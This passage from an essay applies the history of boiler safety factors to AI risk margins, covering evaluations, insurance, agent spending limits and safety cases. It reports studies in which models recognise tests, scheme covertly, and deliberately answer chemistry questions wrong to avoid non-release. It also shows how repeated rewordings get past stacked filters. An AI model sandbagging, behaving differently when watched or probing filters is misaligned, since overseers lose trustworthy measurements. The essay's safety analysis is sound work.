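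Ten years later, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson argued that inventions often come before the science that explains them, and that accidents increase until the science catches up. In her account, early boiler safety devices failed because engineers did not understand what happened inside a boiler. Accident rates fell quickly only once they understood how steam is generated, well after the mid-nineteenth century.

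If she is right, crude margins are a poor substitute for knowledge. The American record supports her only in part. Boilers still killed about 290 people a year in the late 1880s, and the long decline came later. The sulfate rule of 1925 also stopped one kind of cracking without any theory of how cracks spread. But her point holds for the early decades. As long as steamboat men believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could burst a boiler, they had little reason to respect a limit on ordinary pressure. The safety factor depended not on fracture mechanics but on the Franklin Institute's finding that a slow rise in pressure was enough to burst a boiler.

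Leveson also pointed out that software doesn't fail by breaking. She described a chemical reactor in England whose computer controlled both the catalyst and the cooling water. Its programmers had set it to leave every control unchanged and sound an alarm if a fault occurred. The computer had just added catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water when it received a warning of low oil in a gearbox. It therefore kept the water at a low flow, and the reactor overheated. Every part had worked as designed, so stronger parts would not have helped.

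Extra plate thickness protects a boiler against rust, bad steel and faults that nobody has thought of. Software has no obvious equivalent. Engineers usually try duplication instead. Leveson described an experimental NASA aircraft with two versions of its control program, and all the software problems in its flight tests came from the code that managed the duplication.

### Two numbers in the same unit

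A safety factor for an AI system would require two numbers in the same unit, one for what the system does or can do and one for the level at which harm begins.

Training compute is the easiest candidate to measure, and ratios of it are meaningful. But nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, and that amount changes as methods improve. Test scores are closer to what matters, but their scale stops at 100 percent, and doubling a score has no fixed meaning.

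Error rates are a more promising basis for a margin. Suppose a shop lets an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) approve refunds, and the shop can tolerate one wrong payment in 1,000. If the agent makes one in 5,000, the safety factor is five. The shop can check this by running the agent on made-up cases, but it needs about 15,000 without an error to be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than one in 5,000.

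An error rate counts mistakes but doesn't measure how serious each one is. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the Washington research center CSIS, gives examples of what false statements by AI systems can cost. Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, while Google faces a $110 million defamation claim over its AI-written search summaries. A shop can cap the size of a refund, but no similar cap limits what a general-purpose model's mistake can cost.

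AI has one advantage over steel, which is that copies of a model are identical. Testers can attack one copy thousands of times and learn about all of them. A steelmaker could test only a strip cut from beside the plate he sold, and no two plates were quite alike. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, adds that attacking a model is cheap, whereas nobody could stress-test a working nuclear plant.

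Copies of an AI model are identical, so they don't vary as boiler plates do, but they share every flaw. Their uses also vary enormously. The same model behaves differently with other instructions, tools and users, and testers can try only a small share of the combinations. A measured safety factor is therefore realistic for a narrow job in a fixed setting, but much less so for a general-purpose model that anyone can put to any use.

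### Tests that read low

A margin must be larger than the measurement error. A steam gauge that read 15 pounds low, about the largest error Hartford's inspectors found, would have cut the safety factor of a sound boiler like Brockton's from 5 to 4.2.

Errors in AI tests can be much larger than that. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed ways of improving a finished model, such as giving it tools or better prompts. It expressed each gain as the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. Most of the methods had the same effect as increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold.

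In the worst case, the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy left a margin of 1.5. If users later find a method worth a factor of five, the margin drops to 0.3, so the model has passed the danger point without setting off the warning. Keeping a margin of 1.5 would require a thirtyfold buffer. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the larger buffer would move the warning from about nine months before the danger point to about eighteen. That would be expensive for the company but not unreasonable. A crude margin ought to work this way, since it can be made larger than an error that is known to be large.

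Models can also improve too quickly for a test to stay useful. Suppose the best model scores 5 percent on a test, and a regulator sets the danger point at 100 percent. The nominal safety factor is twenty. If a new model scores 95 percent a year later, almost none of that margin is left, and the test can no longer rank models that solve nearly all of it.

An error of unknown size is harder to cover with a margin, and test results may contain such an error if models recognize that they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models tell test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing.

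A model's ability to recognize a test matters if it changes how the model behaves. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Apollo Research used a training method that cut scheming, meaning covert action against the developer's wishes, from over 10 percent of test cases to under 1 percent. But the study that reported this result, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), also found that models misbehaved less when they realized they were being tested, so some of the improvement may exist only in tests.

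Developers can reduce these errors by retraining a copy of the model on the dangerous task itself, which makes it harder for the copy to hide an ability. They can also compare a model's test scores before release with what outside users later achieve with it, and use the gap to set the next margin. That would give them a record of how much their tests underestimate ability, but it would not help with a kind of error they had never seen.

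### Learning from accidents

Boiler explosions were terrible but local, and frequent enough to learn from. Investigators could usually examine the torn plates. Everyday AI harms are also frequent. CSIS cites the Stanford AI Index, which recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55 percent from the year before.

AI failures may be harder to investigate than a burst boiler. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out that companies need not report many AI incidents, and that even the victim may not know AI was involved. If a criminal uses a model to find a flaw in a company's software, the company sees only the break-in. Schwarcz and Wolff expect good statistics on car crashes, which are public and common, but not on most failures of chatbots and agents.

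Reporting rules like Britain's for boiler explosions could fix part of this problem. CSIS wants a national record of AI incidents, modeled on the system American pilots use to report near misses. Schwarcz and Wolff also favor reporting and regret that mandatory reporting of cyberattacks did not start twenty years earlier.

If an AI system could help to kill many thousands of people, however, society cannot wait for a few dozen such catastrophes before choosing a safety factor. Leveson made a related point about modern technology generally, that as single accidents cause greater losses, engineers must put more effort into preventing the first one as well as learning from those that happen.

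Insurers have some track record of estimating rare disasters. According to Trout, American nuclear insurers in the 1970s expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, while the estimate in a government report was once in 20,000. The insurers' estimate had the right order of magnitude, but they were estimating a known kind of accident in roughly similar plants. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout found that insurers price such risks fairly well but fail badly when nobody has thought of the danger. Insurers were unprepared for both the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the long business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic.

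AI failures may also not stay local, because thousands of companies run the same few models and one defect could harm all of them at once. Suppose 10,000 firms each face a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their losses are independent, about ten firms lose money in a typical year, and the total rarely exceeds $20 million. If one shared defect causes all the losses, there are no losses in most years, but once in a thousand years the total is $10 billion. The average annual loss is the same in both cases, but in the second there are no small accidents to give warning.

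### Attackers and models that adapt

Unlike the forces on a boiler, attackers look for weaknesses. Cyber insurers learned this in 2019 and 2020, when ransomware claims rose far beyond what their past figures suggested. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums to keep up.

Repeated attempts can defeat even a large margin. Suppose a company puts three filters on a model, each filter stops nine in ten dangerous requests, and the filters fail independently. One dangerous request in 1,000 gets through all three, so an attacker who tries 1,000 different wordings has a 63 percent chance of at least one success. If the company improves the filters so that only one in 10,000 gets through, the attacker needs 10,000 attempts for the same chance, and he can have a program write them. This tenfold improvement therefore adds little protection against a persistent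 attacker, whereas making a boiler ten times stronger would make it far safer.

Models may also change their behavior in response to a rule. In an example OpenAI published with the 2025 study of scheming, a model read that it might not be released if it did too well on a chemistry test, and then deliberately answered some of the questions wrong. The experimenters had set up this situation, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. But announcing a threshold could distort the measurement it depends on. Trout thinks AI risk will involve less deliberate opposition than cybercrime, except from models that scheme against their makers.

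People also respond to margins, sometimes by cutting into them. Leveson described how the owners of the chemical plant at Bhopal, in India, switched off refrigeration, delayed maintenance and cut staff before the 1984 disaster. Each decision removed only part of the safety margin. A company that has released several models without harm will face the same temptation to treat its margin as waste.

Boilers also had operators who overrode their safeguards. Firemen overloaded safety valves, and at Morewood Lake a false gauge reading led the engineer to have one screwed down. Congress responded by requiring locked valves, and the code required sealed ones on the water column. Similar protection for AI would limit what a system can do, whatever its user or the model itself attempts. An agent without access to a bank account can't empty it, however clever the attacker. Such limits work against an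 adaptive hazard because they don't depend on predicting behavior. They don't protect against harmful information, which people can use once they have read it.

### Insurance and the power to refuse

A boiler inspector could keep a boiler shut down, a power that the assessors now inside AI companies lack. Several proposals would give insurers a similar power. An insurer's refusal to cover a company would matter if customers insisted on insured suppliers or the law required insurance.

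Hartford Steam Boiler, which insured the Brockton boiler and is now called HSB, announced AI liability insurance for small businesses in March 2026. According to *Munich Re's HSB launches AI Liability Insurance for small businesses* (Musselwhite, 2026), the policy covers injuries, property damage and claims over AI-written advertising that some general policies exclude. The customers are firms that use AI, so the policy puts no direct pressure on the companies that train the models.

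The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers a closer parallel to the old practice of inspecting first and insuring afterward. Fortune (2025) reported that it had raised $15 million to combine standards, audits and insurance for AI agents. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* says that AIUC puts a system through thousands of simulated attacks, certifies it if it passes, and then adds insurance backed by the insurer Beazley. AIUC's first public customer was ElevenLabs, which generates artificial voices.

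Trout, who works for AIUC but finished his research before joining, wants to extend the idea to catastrophes. He proposes requiring the few most advanced developers to carry at least $2 billion of insurance against named disasters, and barring them from buying it from their own subsidiaries. Insurers told him they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover, for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the sum insured. He expects the market to fail beyond about $500 million. He would prefer a mutual, an insurer that the AI companies would own jointly, so that each would have a reason to watch the others. If they refused, the government could make insurers form a joint pool. Both arrangements exist for American nuclear plants, and the pool's engineers inspect each plant and set its premium partly by what they find.

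Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would make AI safer, because cyber insurance did so little for computer security. Cyber insurers relied on questionnaires that missed technical details, and they feared losing customers if they asked for more. Most set premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so better security didn't lower the premium. Some supplied lawyers who kept investigation findings out of the record, which lowered the customer's legal risk without reducing the danger.

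Trout agrees that this happened, but says cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and require certain protections. He also argues that crude prices would still do some good, because premiums rise with a company's activity and would slow a reckless race. He is probably right, though a price that ignores precautions slows both careful and careless companies. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* also argues for insurance, but says good models of the risk from frontier AI are still missing.

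For now, many insurers are trying to avoid covering AI. State regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude it from company policies, according to CSIS. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Some losses are covered, some are excluded, and others fall under old policies that don't explicitly do either. Hartford's inspectors could tell the owner of a rejected boiler what to repair, but an AI company facing a blanket exclusion gets no such guidance.

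The insurance cover is also too small. CSIS reports that OpenAI has at most about $300 million of cover, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay to settle one copyright case. An essay in Noema argues that a disaster large enough to bankrupt the developer would exceed any plausible policy, and that beyond this point the developer has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets. The essay argues for punitive damages instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a defined disaster occurs.

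Hartford's customers also had reason to buy insurance whatever the courts decided, because an exploding boiler usually wrecked its owner's own factory. AI developers have less reason to, because a catastrophe caused by AI would mostly harm strangers. Comments published by the Institute for Law & AI (2025) on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* argue that insurance probably won't work unless the law first makes developers liable for the harm.

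### A spending limit for an agent

Consider a company that lets an AI agent buy office supplies and can afford to lose $50,000 if it goes wrong. The danger and the limit are both in dollars, so a safety factor makes sense:

safety factor = affordable loss / (daily limit × number of agents × days before someone checks)

| Arrangement | Largest loss | Safety factor |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, $2,000 a day, checked daily | $2,000 | 25 |
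| One agent, $2,000 a day, checked weekly | $14,000 | 3.6 |
| Five agents, $2,000 a day each, checked weekly | $70,000 | 0.7 |
| Five agents sharing one $2,000 limit, checked weekly | $14,000 | 3.6 |

The largest loss would be the same whether the agent misread a price, followed instructions hidden in a seller's web page, or pursued some aim of its own, so nobody has to know why it might fail. The company can also test the arrangement to destruction by connecting a copy of the agent to a dummy account and trying to make the copy overspend.

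The table assumes that the agents all fail together, which is prudent because they run the same model. It also assumes that the bank or payment system enforces the limit. An agent could override a limit written only into its instructions, much as a fireman could screw down a safety valve. The limit also has to apply to the day's total, since an agent limited to $500 per purchase could make a hundred purchases.

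An agent that can sign contracts, delete files or read customers' passwords might do great harm without spending any money. For these powers, a ban is more useful than a ratio. The company can withhold the permission, as the code banned lap joints in large boilers, or require a person to approve each use. These restrictions make the agent less convenient to use, and a person who approves hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them. The company can measure this problem by planting errors and counting how often its checkers catch them.

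### A threshold for biological weapons

Suppose a developer wants to stop well short of a model that would give someone serious help in making a biological weapon. The developer would need to know how much the model raises an attacker's chance of success. Nobody can test that directly, so researchers might ask volunteers to perform harmless laboratory tasks, half with the model's help and half without.

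Suppose a trial has 75 people in each group, and four in each finish the task. With so few successes, the result is compatible with the model doing anything from cutting the success rate to a quarter to nearly quadrupling it. Narrowing the uncertainty to roughly 30 percent either way would take 25 times as many people, or 3,750 in total, if success rates stayed about the same. The developer would also need to repeat the trial for later models.

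Even a perfect trial would not measure what real attackers could do, because they may have more training, more time and different equipment, and the trial's harmless task may be easier or harder than the real one. The developer would also have to know how likely an attacker is to succeed without the model. A tenfold increase raises a one-in-a-million chance to one in 100,000, but it raises a one-in-100 chance to one in ten. A developer who didn't know the starting chance would be like a boiler engineer who knew the pressure but not the strength of the plate. The engineer could choose a lower pressure to add a margin, but could not tell whether the resulting safety factor was five or one half.

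The boiler code allowed no pressure at all in a boiler with a cracked lengthwise seam. A developer could likewise treat a model as dangerous as soon as tests can no longer rule out that it is, and apply the strongest safeguards from then on. This rule is cautious, but it isn't a measured margin. It would restrict some harmless models, just as the code condemned some cracked boilers that would have held for years. It would also fail if the tests missed a dangerous ability, as people missed the crack at Brockton.

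### Arguments in place of a margin

AI developers and researchers have turned to safety cases where they can't measure a margin. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear engineers formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on conventional safety engineering, say AI safety cases have lost much of what made the method useful. Typically, the developer tests a finished model, finds no serious problem and argues that it is safe to release. In aviation, they write, an engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design and manufacture, and its final tests are only one part of the argument. They want AI safety cases to begin before training and continue until the model is retired. Otherwise the document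 risks becoming "paper safety", a formality that confirms what the company already wanted to do.

Boiler history supports their view. Some badly cracked boilers passed the hydrostatic test, so the code also controlled the steel, the rivet holes and the curve of the plates. But those rules drew on known causes of failure. Feakins and colleagues suggest comparable steps for AI, such as changing the training data to limit what a model knows about weapons, yet they accept that such knowledge can't be removed completely. They also acknowledge that the industry has no agreed standards on which to base such requirements, and that many of the numerical methods used elsewhere will work poorly for AI. A developer could therefore document every stage of its work and still not know which stages had made the model safer.

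A long argument also accumulates doubt. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined part of a case that a model could not help with cyberattacks. The fragment had seven components, all of which had to hold. If they are independent, the confidence in the whole is the product of the seven:

| Confidence in each component | Confidence in the whole |
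|---|---|
| 90 percent | 48 percent |
| 95 percent | 70 percent |
| 99.3 percent | 95 percent |

Barrett and colleagues thought 99.3 percent would be very hard to reach, especially for judgments about the future, and a full safety case has many more components. They suggest several different arguments for the same claim might help. Two independent arguments, each 90 percent certain, would leave a 1 percent chance that both are wrong. But if both rely on tests that the model can recognize, one mistake could invalidate both.
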